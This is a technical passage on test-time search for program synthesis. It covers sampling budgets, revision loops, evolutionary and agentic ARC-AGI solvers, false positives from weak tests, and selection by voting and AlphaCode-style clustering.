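The researchers also read ten of the false positives. Some had logic errors. For example, one program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. Others failed on unusual inputs, such as an empty list, or were too slow for the larger extended tests. The problem descriptions do not always say what should happen with unusual inputs, so some of these programs may have followed a reasonable reading of the task.

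Later work supports the idea that accuracy has a ceiling. Iyengar used a formula like the one above, averaged over easy and hard problems, to predict accuracy with up to 8,192 samples per problem from only 32. In a simulation where the check accepted some wrong answers, the predictions were off by 1.9 points on average, compared with 7.6 for a power law fitted to the same 32 samples, which has no ceiling. The difference was much smaller with real tests on CodeContests, where the formula was off by 2.1 points and the power law by 2.8.

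One of Iyengar's other results seems to contradict Stroebl and colleagues. On HumanEval, wrong programs from stronger models are more likely to pass the original tests, with the rate rising from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but the ceiling on accuracy depends on the share of passing programs that are wrong, which can fall even as that rate rises. Suppose a weak model writes 10 correct programs out of 100, and 1.5% of the other 90 pass. About 12% of its passing programs are then wrong. If a strong model writes 90 correct programs out of 100 and 31% of the other 10 pass, only about 3% of its passing programs are wrong, because it writes far fewer wrong programs.

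### When wrong answers have a cost

In the formula, accuracy never falls as the number of samples grows. Accuracy is the right measure for ARC, where a wrong answer scores the same as a blank. But in software, a wrong program that passes its tests may end up in use, and the damage can outweigh the benefit of a correct program.

Suppose a correct program earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points, and submitting nothing earns 0. On a single task, let p be the probability that a sample is correct and f the probability that it is wrong but passes the training examples. If nothing has passed yet, another sample is worth p − cf points on average. This value doesn't depend on how many samples have already failed, so the solver should either continue until one passes or never start. A limited budget can be best only when the solver faces a mixture of tasks and doesn't know which are hard, because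 each failed sample then makes it more likely that the current task is hard.

Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model that divides tasks into easy and hard, using values they estimated for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total. Llama's programs are correct 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones. Correct programs always pass the tests, and wrong ones pass a quarter of the time. The table shows what these values imply per 100 tasks.

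| Samples per task | Right programs submitted | Wrong programs submitted | Wrong share of submissions | Score if a wrong program costs 1 | Score if a wrong program costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 11 | 16% | 45 | 12 |
| 2 | 64 | 17 | 21% | 47 | −4 |
| 3 | 67 | 21 | 24% | 46 | −17 |
| 10 | 71 | 28 | 28% | 43 | −41 |

The first sample solves most of the easy tasks. Later samples mainly go to hard tasks, where a program that passes the training examples is more likely to be wrong than right. The best number of samples is therefore two if a wrong program loses 1 point, one if it loses 4, and zero if it loses 10.

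Stroebl and colleagues' experiments with real samples gave similar results. Even with no charge for generating samples, the best budget for two Llama 3.1 models and two Code Llama models was at most five samples when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good. When wrong programs did less harm, the best budget for some models was much higher. The false-positive share rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

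*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics. Human experts checked answers that an automatic checker had accepted, and more of them were wrong on problems where the model had needed many attempts. The number of failed attempts before a program passes therefore helps in judging whether to trust the program.

### SOAR: more samples or a better model

Sampling alone can be a very inefficient way to improve a weak model's accuracy on ARC. Pourcel and colleagues tested this with SOAR, a system that trains a model on its own attempts at writing programs. The table shows results for Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, on the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1.

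| Method | Programs per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 1 | 1.00% |
| Independent samples | 6,000 | 5.63% |
| 3,000 samples, then 3,000 revisions | 6,000 | 14.25% |
| Samples and revisions after self-training | 6,000 | 36.25% |

Going from one sample to 6,000 takes between 12 and 13 doublings, so each doubling added less than 0.4 points on average. Greenblatt gained about eight times as much per doubling with the much stronger GPT-4o. Using half the same budget for revision more than doubled the number of tasks solved, and training the model more than doubled it again.

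The training works in rounds:

1. The model writes 3,000 programs and 3,000 revisions for each of the 400 public training tasks.
2. SOAR turns programs, including failed ones, into new training examples by changing the task to fit the program.
3. It keeps up to 50 of these per task, half from the most accurate programs and half from the least accurate.
4. It adds up to 50 successful revisions per task, so that the model also learns how to correct programs.
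5. It trains the original model on all of this and uses the trained model for the next round.

The second step, called *hindsight relabelling*, works because every program is a correct answer to some task. In the list example, the program that moves the first number to the end turns [3,2,1] into [2,1,3], which is wrong if the rule is "sort". Changing the output of that pair to [2,1,3] makes the program fit all three pairs, so SOAR can then train the model on these pairs with the program as the solution.

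Training on failed programs improved accuracy, but the gain depended on which programs were selected. On the public training tasks, a 14-billion-parameter version of the model solved 29.3% with 3,000 samples before training. Training only on correct programs raised this to 34.7%, and training on the mixture of accurate and inaccurate relabelled programs raised it to 36.5%. Relabelled programs picked at random raised it to only 32.4%.

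The 7B model reached its final score of 36.25% partly by learning from other models' data. When Pourcel and colleagues trained it only on its own search data, it reached 19.9% on the evaluation tasks. When they used data from all five models in the study, including some more than ten times its size, it reached 33.0%. The rest of the gain came from two further rounds on the evaluation tasks, in which SOAR used the tasks' training pairs but not the correct test outputs.

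Pourcel and colleagues report that the untrained 7B model stopped improving after about 5,200 attempts. This alone is weak evidence of a limit, because the standard number of attempts was 6,000, and even at Greenblatt's rate the last 800 would have added only about 0.6 points. It is more convincing that the untrained model still did far worse than the trained model when Pourcel and colleagues gave it 12,600 attempts, which took as much computing power as one round of search, training and a second search. More attempts raise only k in the formula, while training can raise p on many tasks at once.

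### Failures to find and failures to choose

A solver can fail a task because none of its candidates is correct, or because it has a correct candidate but submits a wrong one. The gap between oracle accuracy and the accuracy of the submitted answers is the share of tasks that fail for the second reason, as in Li and Ellis's text-editing tasks.

Pourcel and colleagues got their best result by pooling the candidates of all five trained models, 30,000 per task, and choosing two answers by a weighted vote. This solved 52.00% of the evaluation tasks, with an oracle accuracy of 57.25%. The table compares this result with two from other kinds of task.

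| Tasks and method | Solved | Right candidate found but not chosen | No right candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation tasks, five SOAR models | 52.0% | 5.3% | 42.8% |
| Text editing, Li and Ellis's method | 82% | 6% | 12% |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 10,000 samples | 41.4% | 57.0% | 1.6% |

On ARC, the pooled system failed 192 of the 400 tasks. It had no correct candidate for 171 of these, so perfect selection would have solved only the other 21. Selection can matter more with other models and tasks. On the easier public training tasks, accuracy with perfect (oracle) selection was on average 9.5 percentage points higher than with the actual selection method.

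On MATH the balance was reversed. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 put a right answer among the samples for another 15.5% of the problems, but the share the solver got right rose by less than one percentage point. On nearly all the problems where it had previously found no right answer, the solver now found one but failed to choose it.

CodeContests is closer to ARC. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs by three models on the example tests that come with the problems, and these tests rarely accepted a wrong program. For most problems, no model wrote a correct program, so better selection could have done little for them. Using several models helps only if they fail on different problems. On MATH, the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80 across problems. Splitting the budget between the two added 1.6 points, but would have added 5 if their failures had been unrelated.

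## Repeated revision and keeping the best program so far

A solver that only draws fresh samples makes no use of its failures. A revision loop does, by repeatedly asking the model to correct the best-so-far program. In its simplest form it looks like this:

```
function revise(training_pairs, budget):
    best = sample(model, training_pairs)
    best_score = score(best, training_pairs)

    repeat up to (budget - 1) times:
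        if best_score is perfect:
            stop
        errors = outputs of best that differ from the correct ones
        new = sample(model, training_pairs + best + errors)
        new_score = score(new, training_pairs)
        if new_score > best_score:
            best = new
            best_score = new_score

    return best
```

Suppose the first program for the list task moves the smallest number to the front. It gets [2,1] and [5,4] right but turns [3,2,1] into [1,3,2]. The solver stores it with a score of two pairs out of three, then shows the model the code, the failed input, the wrong output and the correct output, [1,2,3]. If the model replies with a program that sorts the list, all three pairs pass, the new program replaces the old one and the loop stops. If the new program gets two pairs or fewer right, the solver discards it and asks again about the stored program.

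Asking the model again helps only if its replies vary, so the solver needs a temperature well above zero or a different prompt each time. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that shows the model all its earlier attempts and their results, and picks the best attempt at the end.

### Partial credit and ties

With three training pairs, the number of pairs a program solves can take only four values, so many useful revisions would leave it unchanged. Solvers therefore often give partial credit for each correct cell. The developer ctpang, for example, ranks programs by the number of pairs they solve and breaks ties by their average share of correct cells.

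As in Greenblatt's fallback, a raw cell count favours programs that change nothing. Imbue corrects for this by giving a copy of the input 0.2 points and an output with every cell right 1.0, of which 0.1 is a bonus for getting the whole grid right. If the scale is linear in between, an imperfect output scores

0.2 + 0.7 × (a − a₀) / (1 − a₀),

where a is its share of correct cells and a₀ is the share that a copy of the input would get. Scores below zero count as zero. In a task where 80% of the cells stay the same, an output with 90% of its cells right scores 0.55.

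Even a corrected cell count does not measure how close a program is to the right rule. A program that draws the right pattern one column too far to the left may get most of the pattern's cells wrong, even though changing one number would fix it. Trelis looked for another measure for training its models but found nothing better than matching cells, which it calls a crude proxy.

Programs can still tie when partial credit is given. In the list task, moving the smallest number to the front and moving the first number to the end both solve two pairs and put five of the seven numbers in the right place. But on the test input [2,3,1], the first program correctly outputs [1,2,3], while the second outputs [3,1,2]. The loop above keeps whichever program it found first. Replacing the stored program on a tie would keep the newer one, which would at least give the model a different program to revise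 next.

### When to stop and what to return

Stopping at the first perfect score saves money but leaves the solver with no second passing program to compare with the first. Trelis considered moving on from a task after finding five passing programs, or after 256 attempts if none had solved even one pair. It tested these rules only a little because its scores were too low for them to matter much.

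On short coding problems, most of the improvement from revision comes early. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) let seven models revise their failed programs up to four times on HumanEval and MBPP. The first two revisions produced 76–95% of the total gain. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) allowed eight retries on MBPP+ and found that the first two produced about half of the gain and the last ones added almost nothing.

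If no program passes, the last one may be worse than an earlier one, because a revision can break something that worked. On one of Arimbur's HumanEval problems, Llama 4 Maverick first wrote a program that gave a wrong output, then one with an undefined name, then two more that gave wrong outputs, and finally one that ran out of time. Returning the best program instead of the last takes almost no extra computation, since the solver has already scored them all.

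When no program passes every training pair, the best one cannot be fully correct. It may still get the test input right, as the program that moves the smallest number to the front does. ARC solvers therefore usually submit the outputs of their two highest-scoring programs.

### Why a rising training score can mislead

In this loop the best training score can never fall, because the solver replaces the stored program only when the score rises, but accuracy on new inputs can. Suppose the model responds to the failure on [3,2,1] with a program that reverses the list. The new program solves all three training pairs and replaces the one that moves the smallest number to the front, but it gets the test input wrong. The training score rises from two thirds to one, while accuracy on lists of three different numbers falls from one half to one sixth, because the old program sorts three of the six possible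 orders correctly and the new one sorts only one.

The training score can also rise when nothing has improved. Suppose each candidate has a 0.5 chance of being right on any input, independently of the others, and there are four training pairs. A candidate passes all four with probability 0.5⁴, or 1/16. The chance that at least one of 20 candidates does so is

1 − (15/16)²⁰ = 72.5%.

The program that passes still has an expected accuracy of 0.5 on a new input, because it passed the four pairs by luck. The table shows the effect of trying more candidates.

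| Candidates tried | Average best training score | Chance that at least one passes all four pairs | Expected accuracy of the best on a new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 out of 4 | 6.3% | 50% |
| 5 | 3.1 out of 4 | 27.6% | 50% |
| 20 | 3.7 out of 4 | 72.5% | 50% |
| 100 | 4.0 out of 4 | 99.8% | 50% |

Someone who saw only the training scores would think the solver had gone from mediocre to nearly perfect.

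Keeping the best program does help when some candidates are better than others. Suppose half of them are right on 90% of inputs and the other half on 10%, so the average is still 50%. A good candidate passes all four training pairs 66% of the time and a bad one 0.01% of the time, so nearly every program that passes is a good one, with an expected accuracy of about 90%.

Luck matters more when the score varies from run to run. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) studied searches for programs that call a language model several times to answer questions from a mathematics competition. The programs that each search selected did more than 10% worse on the next year's questions, while majority voting, which involved no search, lost only about 5%. The new questions were probably harder, but that does not explain the whole drop, because in ten more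 runs on the original questions the selected programs also scored lower than they had when they were selected.

### Learning from an error or patching it

A revision responds to a particular failure, so it can be better or worse than a fresh sample. For example, the earlier program that moves the smallest number to the front fails on [3,2,1]. The model might revise it to sort the other numbers too, which would make it work on every list. Or the model might only add a line that returns [1,2,3] when the input is [3,2,1]. Both revisions raise the training score to three out of three, but the program with the added line is still wrong on half of all new lists of three numbers.

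A model can revise a program by adding a patch for each training pair the program fails. A program that is right on half of its inputs then needs at most four patches to pass four training pairs, and its accuracy on new inputs hardly changes. If the model instead uses each failure to correct the program's general method, accuracy on new inputs rises along with the training score.

Most models presumably find the real rule in some revisions and only patch the failures in others. Suppose 10% of revisions find the rule, 30% only patch the failures, and the rest still fail. Then one in four passing programs is right, and neither more rounds of revision nor more fresh samples change that share. The share rises only if the feedback helps the model find the rule more than it helps it write patches.

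On HumanEval, Arimbur's models eventually fixed about 77% of programs that failed because of an undefined name and 66% of those with a syntax error, but only 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong answer. An error message about an undefined name identifies almost exactly what to fix, while a wrong answer shows only that the logic is wrong somewhere. The same is true when an ARC program runs but outputs the wrong grid.

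More detailed feedback may help. On 40 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, ctpang found that showing the model how its outputs differed from the correct ones improved the results significantly. Arimbur also tried asking models to work out the cause of an error before fixing it. With this prompt, two rounds of revision raised Llama 3.3 70B's score by 12.2 percentage points, compared with 6.7 when the prompt only showed the error. However, results on the same model varied by several points between runs.

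### Berman's evolutionary search

An evolutionary search keeps a whole population of programs and revises the most promising ones. In December 2024 Jeremy Berman used this approach to score 53.6% on 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, a result confirmed in ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Greenblatt's system had scored 43%. As described by Berman, in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, the search used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and wrote at most 500 programs per task. Its main part works as follows:

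1. The model writes 250 programs. The solver ranks them by the number of training pairs they solve and then by the number of correct cells.
2. If any program solves every pair, the solver stops and uses the two best programs.
3. Otherwise, it takes the ten best programs and asks for ten revisions of each.
4. It then revises the five best of the new programs, and continues for up to four generations in all.
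5. If it still has no perfect program, it submits the outputs of the two best programs from any generation.

Revising only the highest-scoring programs can lead to a dead end. In Berman's example, 30 programs solve the first two training pairs and a single program solves the third. A solver that keeps only the top ten loses the program that solves the third pair. Berman therefore ran a second search in parallel. Its prompts combined several programs and included, for each training pair, at least one program that had solved it, if any had. These longer prompts cost more, and models tend to attend less to each part of a long prompt, so he kept the ordinary revisions as well.

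The system by ctpang picks programs for the prompt at random, favoring those with higher scores, so it does not always choose the current best. It also picks from a library of programs written for other tasks, which held 538 programs before the final run. With ten new programs per task from xAI's Grok-4 model, the system scored 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

Berman tested whether several generations were better than one, using 60 training tasks and 200 model calls per task. One generation of 200 programs solved 42 tasks and four generations of 50 solved 45, a difference that could easily be chance. Nineteen of the 45 solutions came from the later generations, but sampling more programs from scratch would also have solved many of those tasks, since the single generation did nearly as well. Berman noticed that revision was most useful when many programs were only one or two cells away from the correct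 output.

In 2025 Berman switched from Python programs to plain English instructions because, as *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* explains, the rules in ARC-AGI-2 were often too complex to write as neat Python. Grok-4 wrote the instructions, and other copies of the model applied them to each training input as if it were the test input. The solver scored the resulting grids as before. It started with 30 sets of instructions. If none was perfect, it revised the best five one at a time. If that failed too, it combined the best five in one prompt and asked for five new versions. With at most 40 candidates per task, it scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at $8.42 per task and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, then a record.

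Checking English instructions is less exact than checking Python programs, because a model can follow the same instructions correctly once and wrongly the next time. A perfect training score may therefore be partly luck, as in Gideoni and colleagues' experiment. It is also unclear how much the change to English helped, since ctpang scored only 3.4 points lower on ARC-AGI-2 using the same model to write Python programs.

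### Imbue's system

Imbue's solver, from February 2026, also keeps a population of programs for each task. It starts with a program that returns the input unchanged. In each iteration it picks programs to revise, favouring those with high scores, and shows the model the code and a picture of each output with the wrong cells highlighted. Sometimes it asks for a small correction and sometimes for a different reading of the task, so that the search covers more than one idea. A quarter of the time it shows the model three programs and asks for one that combines them. It adds a new program only if its output differs from that of the program it revises on at least one training or test input, which keeps out revisions that only reword the code.

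The search runs for up to 16 iterations but stops early once two programs score above a set threshold. Most tasks finish well before the limit. For each test input, the solver submits the two best-scoring different outputs.

A program's score has three parts:

- **Correctness (90%)** is the partial-credit score on the training pairs described above.
- **Transfer (7%)** is a language model's judgement of how well the program handles the test inputs, whose correct outputs it does not know. It can catch a program that looks only for red lines when a test input has a yellow one.
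- **Simplicity (3%)** is higher for shorter programs with fewer fixed values, especially fixed colours.

Points for transfer and simplicity can also rank a program that fails a training pair above one that passes all three. A program that passes all three but gets nothing for transfer or simplicity scores 0.90. If Imbue averages correctness over the pairs, a program with one wrong cell in one pair and full marks for transfer scores about 0.94 (0.87 for correctness plus 0.07 for transfer). The best program's training score can therefore fall during the search, which may be an improvement if the judgement about transfer is right.

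The table shows Imbue's results on the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks.

| Model | Alone | With Imbue's system | Cost per task | Share of failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.1% | 34.0% | $2.67 | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% | $2.42 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | 95.1% | $8.71 | 59% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro gained the fewest points because it had little room to improve, but its gain was the largest relative to the number of tasks it had failed alone. Imbue compared its system's scores with each model's ordinary score, not with the score the model would get from the same number of fresh samples, so the gains include the benefit of making more attempts as well as the benefits of revision and the extra scores.

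### Revision and fresh sampling at equal budget

Verma compared revision with fresh sampling on the 378 problems of MBPP+. Three sizes of the Qwen2.5-Coder model each attempted every problem once, then retried those they failed up to eight times. The four versions of the experiment differed only in what Verma added to the prompt before each retry. The table shows the share of problems solved.

| Added to the prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
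|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh sample) | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| The failed program and a note that it is wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| The failed program and the test results | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with a request to explain the error first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

For the smallest model, revising with the test results raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over a single attempt, while drawing fresh samples raised it by 18.3 points. For the largest model, the differences were small enough to be chance. Showing the test results did not help measurably more than only saying that the program was wrong, at any model size.

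Verma attributes the penalty to models sticking too closely to their first attempt. When the prompt contained the failed program, 33–68% of retries were almost identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2–14% for fresh samples. The penalty was largest for the weakest model tested, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, whose solve rate was 13.8 points lower when it saw its failed program with the bare note. That makes sense if weak models tend to start from worse programs.

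Arimbur's results for larger models are more favourable to revision. The table compares five attempts of each kind on HumanEval.

| Model | Revision | Fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |

Revision also used 11–54% fewer tokens. However, Arimbur used a temperature of zero for revision and 0.8 for fresh samples, so the differences may not be due to revision alone. The differences in problems solved are also small, at most six of the 164.

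Both experiments used the same tests to provide feedback and to judge whether a program was correct, so a patch that satisfied only those tests would count as a success for revision. This makes Verma's negative result more convincing and Arimbur's positive result less convincing.

On ARC, the benefit of revision depends on the model and on how many samples the solver has already drawn. Greenblatt gained 13 points from one round of revision, and revision more than doubled the score of SOAR's untrained 7B model. On ARC-AGI-2, however, Trelis never gained more from revising programs than from drawing the same number of fresh samples. Julien Pourcel told the Trelis team that even on ARC-AGI-1, revision had required models with more than 14 billion parameters, which is hard to reconcile with the published result for SOAR's 7B model.

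Trelis argues that revision is worthwhile only once fresh samples have stopped helping much, probably after hundreds or thousands of them. Greenblatt's figures allow a rough check. If each doubling of the number of samples adds 3 points, the k-th sample adds about

3 / (k × ln 2) = 4.3/k points.

Greenblatt's 3,040 revisions added 13 points, or 0.0043 points each on average, about as much as the 1,000th fresh sample would add. For that system, a revision would therefore add more than another fresh sample only after about 1,000 samples. Trelis could not run that many in the 12 hours the competition allowed. Its best entry used 64 samples and 32 revisions per task and scored 1.67%.

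The turning point may come much earlier with a stronger model. Misaki and colleagues' method, AB-MCTS, chooses at each step between sampling a new program and revising an existing one. It estimates a range of likely scores for each option, draws a random value from each range, and takes the option with the highest value, so options with uncertain prospects still get tried occasionally. Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* reports that, with 250 calls per task to OpenAI's o4-mini, AB-MCTS found a correct program for 27.5% of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks, compared with 23% for fresh sampling, a difference of about five tasks. The gap widened after about 50 calls. Both percentages are oracle accuracy, which counts a task as solved if any of the generated programs is correct.

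Misaki and colleagues also tested the method on CodeContests, choosing programs by their results on the public tests and grading them on hidden ones. With both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, the method beat fresh sampling at the largest budgets, so the gain there did not come only from revising programs to pass the public tests.

A simple search can do as well as a complicated one. Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system with many settings, with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems, spending $20 on each. Fresh sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other method showed the model a random selection of its earlier programs that had run without errors, whatever their scores, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. This suggests that including earlier programs in the prompt can help even if the solver does not pick the best ones. In ten machine-learning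 competitions, the method with earlier programs matched or beat the specialised system AIDE in six, while fresh sampling did so in two.

Revision can keep raising the training score after fresh sampling has stalled. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) describes a search for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. Each run used 64 programs from Claude Haiku 4.5. With fresh sampling, the best score hardly rose after the first few programs, but with evolutionary search it kept rising. These scores came from the 16 network recordings used in the search, so they do not by themselves show that the later programs would work better on new traffic.

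### Agents that run their own code

In the systems above, ordinary code decides when to run a program, when to ask for a revision and when to stop. By 2026, several ARC solvers left these decisions to the model. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) describes one that gives a model a Python session whose variables persist between steps. The session contains the training pairs, the test inputs, and functions for scoring partly correct grids and for calling other agents. The agent can write a program, run it on the training pairs, look at the mistakes and try again. It can also pass part of the work to up to nine other agents, for instance to explore a different rule. When it decides it has finished, it returns a program with an explanation of the rule.

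The table shows Symbolica's results on the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks, with two attempts per task. When run on their own, the models reasoned about each task without the Python session.

| Model | Alone | Cost per task | With agents | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.2% | $1.37 | 49.6% | $10.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.3% | $2.05 | 70.3% | $5.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.0% | $3.81 | 85.3% | $6.94 |

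The score for GPT-5.2 alone counts 13 tasks without a result as failures; on the other 107 it scored 59.8%. The agents cost about two to eight times as much as the models alone, so the budgets were not equal. The additional agents may have contributed little. Symbolica cites a similar system by Chakravorty and colleagues that gave GPT-5.2 a Python session but no way to call other agents. That system scored 68.3% and solved about two fewer tasks than Symbolica's.

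An agent of this kind can run its program on the test inputs before submitting it. If the program crashes on them or leaves them unchanged, the agent can write a more general version. A loop that stops at the first perfect training score would miss these failures.

Candidates are harder to count when an agent writes the programs, because it may test dozens before it returns one. A single submitted program that passes may therefore be the best of many. Unlike the model in LLM-PV, Symbolica's agent has all the training pairs from the start, so its final program's score on them is not an independent check.

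An April 2026 entry in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* describes a similar loop by Noemon, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro proposes, checks and refines instructions, and a judge chooses among the candidates. The solver scored 92.5% on the public training tasks of ARC-AGI-2, at $4 per task. These tasks are easier than the evaluation tasks that Imbue and Symbolica used.

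## Choosing among programs that all pass

Suppose 40 programs reproduce all three training pairs of the list task but disagree on the test input [2,3,1]:

| Output | Programs | Typical rule | Share of programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1,2,3] | 22 | Sort from low to high | 55% |
| [1,3,2] | 10 | Reverse the list | 25% |
| [2,3,1] | 8 | Sort only if the first number is the largest | 20% |

If the solver picks a program at random, its chance of being right equals the share of programs that are correct. This is 55% if the setter meant "sort" and 25% if the setter meant "reverse". *Majority voting* groups the programs by output and submits the output of the largest group, even if that group contains fewer than half of them. Here it submits [1,2,3], which is right if the setter meant "sort" and wrong otherwise.

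If the task allows two answers, the solver submits [1,2,3] and [1,3,2]. Two programs picked at random would include at least one of the 22 sorting programs only 80% of the time, because both might come from the smaller groups.

Programs in the same group can follow different rules. A program that counts up from the smallest number to the largest also returns [1,2,3], and one that swaps the first and last numbers also returns [1,3,2]. On ARC this doesn't matter, because only the output is scored. But someone who wants to reuse a program on other lists still has to choose one from the group.

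Picking a passing program at random is equally reliable whether 40 or 4,000 programs pass, but the reliability of a vote depends on how many programs vote. The table shows how often the vote is right when there are only two possible outputs and each passing program independently has the same chance of giving the right one.

| Passing programs | Each is right 55% of the time | Each is right 45% of the time |
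|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 41 | 74% | 26% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Sampling more programs makes voting more accurate on tasks where the right output is the most common one, and less accurate on tasks where it isn't. The right output can win without a majority if the wrong programs disagree with one another. For example, it wins with 30% of the programs if seven wrong outputs have 10% each.

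### Shared mistakes and near copies

If the intended answer to the list task was "reverse", voting fails because the model writes sorting programs more often than reversing ones. Drawing more samples from the same prompt would only increase the sorting programs' majority.

The 22 votes for sorting are also weaker evidence than 22 people reaching the same answer independently, since one model wrote all the programs from one prompt. If the programs differ only in variable names, the votes mainly show that the model tends to write that function. Revision can make this worse, because a solver that revises one program 20 times may end up with 20 near copies that all contain the original mistake. The size of the group then depends on how the search divided its attempts among programs.

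Counting each output only once would remove this effect but also discard useful information. *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (Lee, Koo and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of choosing a passing program at random on 119 text-editing tasks. Choosing from all the passing programs solved 66.6% of the tasks, while treating programs with identical test outputs as one solved only 37.6%, so correct programs were usually more common than programs giving any particular wrong output.

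Software engineers studied shared mistakes long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. An experiment by Knight and Leveson found that such versions often failed on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this also happens with programs written by twelve language models for 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently, which implies that independent failures would have given a reliability of roughly 0.95. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the expected gain. Using different models helped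 much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

Voting can still help when programs' mistakes overlap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested 48 programs, and every possible group of three, on a million inputs. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a vote among three failed on 131. Of the 17,296 groups, 11,844 (68%) never failed. However, 10,296 of those included at least two of the 27 programs that never failed by themselves, which guarantees a correct majority. Among the 7,000 groups with at most one such program, voting removed every failure in about 22%.

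### SOAR and Poetiq

SOAR, the self-training ARC solver, also gives votes to programs that fail some training pairs. Pourcel and colleagues group all the programs for a task by their test output and add up the training scores in each group. A program that solves every training pair adds 1, and one that solves two of three adds two thirds. A failing program can still get the test input right, so its vote may be useful.

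With this rule, a large group of failing programs can outscore a smaller group of passing ones. Suppose that, besides the 40 passing programs, 36 programs move the first number to the end, which solves two of the three pairs. Their output, [3,1,2], scores 36 × 2/3 = 24, more than the 22 points for [1,2,3].

The paper's appendix gives a different formula:

score = number of programs + 1,000 × average training score.

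This formula gives [1,2,3] a score of 1,022 and [3,1,2] a score of about 703, so it chooses [1,2,3], the output of the passing programs. The two formulas can therefore choose different outputs, but when only passing programs vote, both choose the output of the largest group.

Poetiq, an AI company, always ranks passing programs ahead of failing ones. Its solver runs several copies of a revision loop on the same task, each with different random choices. The company's open ranking code, by Hale (2025), then orders the results as follows:

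1. It groups results with identical test outputs.
2. It ranks the groups of passing programs by size.
3. It places the groups of failing programs after them, also ranked by size. If two have the same size, the one whose best program has more partial credit comes first.
4. It lists one program from every group before it lists a second from any group, so the first two answers differ whenever there are at least two groups.

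One optional setting adds the votes of failing programs to a passing group with the same output. Another breaks ties between passing groups by the number of revision rounds, and can favour either early or late solutions. Favouring early solutions would fit the evidence that answers found after many failed attempts are more often wrong.

*ARC Prize 2025 Results & Analysis* (ARC Prize, 2025) reports a verified score of 54% on ARC-AGI-2 for Poetiq's solver with Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 31% for the model alone. The cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31. The extra attempts and revisions probably account for much of the improvement, and the two scores do not show how much the ranking rule added.

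### AlphaCode

An ARC solver usually has one test input on which to compare programs. In programming contests, a solver can make up more inputs and see where its programs disagree, as DeepMind's AlphaCode did. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, describe the selection in three steps:

1. AlphaCode runs every program on the example tests in the problem statement, of which there are usually one or two. About 99% of the programs fail.
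2. A second model writes new test inputs, without outputs. AlphaCode runs the remaining programs on them and groups those that behave identically.
3. It submits one program from each group, from the largest to the smallest, up to the limit of ten submissions.

Tens of thousands of programs can pass the example tests, and many of them do the same thing. Without grouping programs by their outputs on new inputs, AlphaCode might use several of its ten submissions on equivalent programs. The new inputs don't have to be valid for the problem, since an invalid one may still show that two programs differ.

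Grouping raised the share of validation problems solved from 31.8% to 34.2% with the largest model and a million programs. With a smaller model, it added about four percentage points at a million programs and nothing at 1,000. The lack of improvement at 1,000 is expected, because about ten or fewer of those programs pass and AlphaCode can submit them all. Even with grouping, AlphaCode solved far fewer problems than it would have with perfect selection.

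The made-up inputs show where programs differ but not which output is right. AlphaCode still assumes that correct programs give the same outputs while wrong ones differ from each other, so a wrong rule that the model writes often will rank near the top of its list.

Li, Choi and colleagues also checked how often programs that pass all of a benchmark's tests are wrong. From each collection, they took 50 problems that their one-billion-parameter model had apparently solved and read one passing program for each problem.

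| Collection | Tests per problem | Passing programs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 62% |
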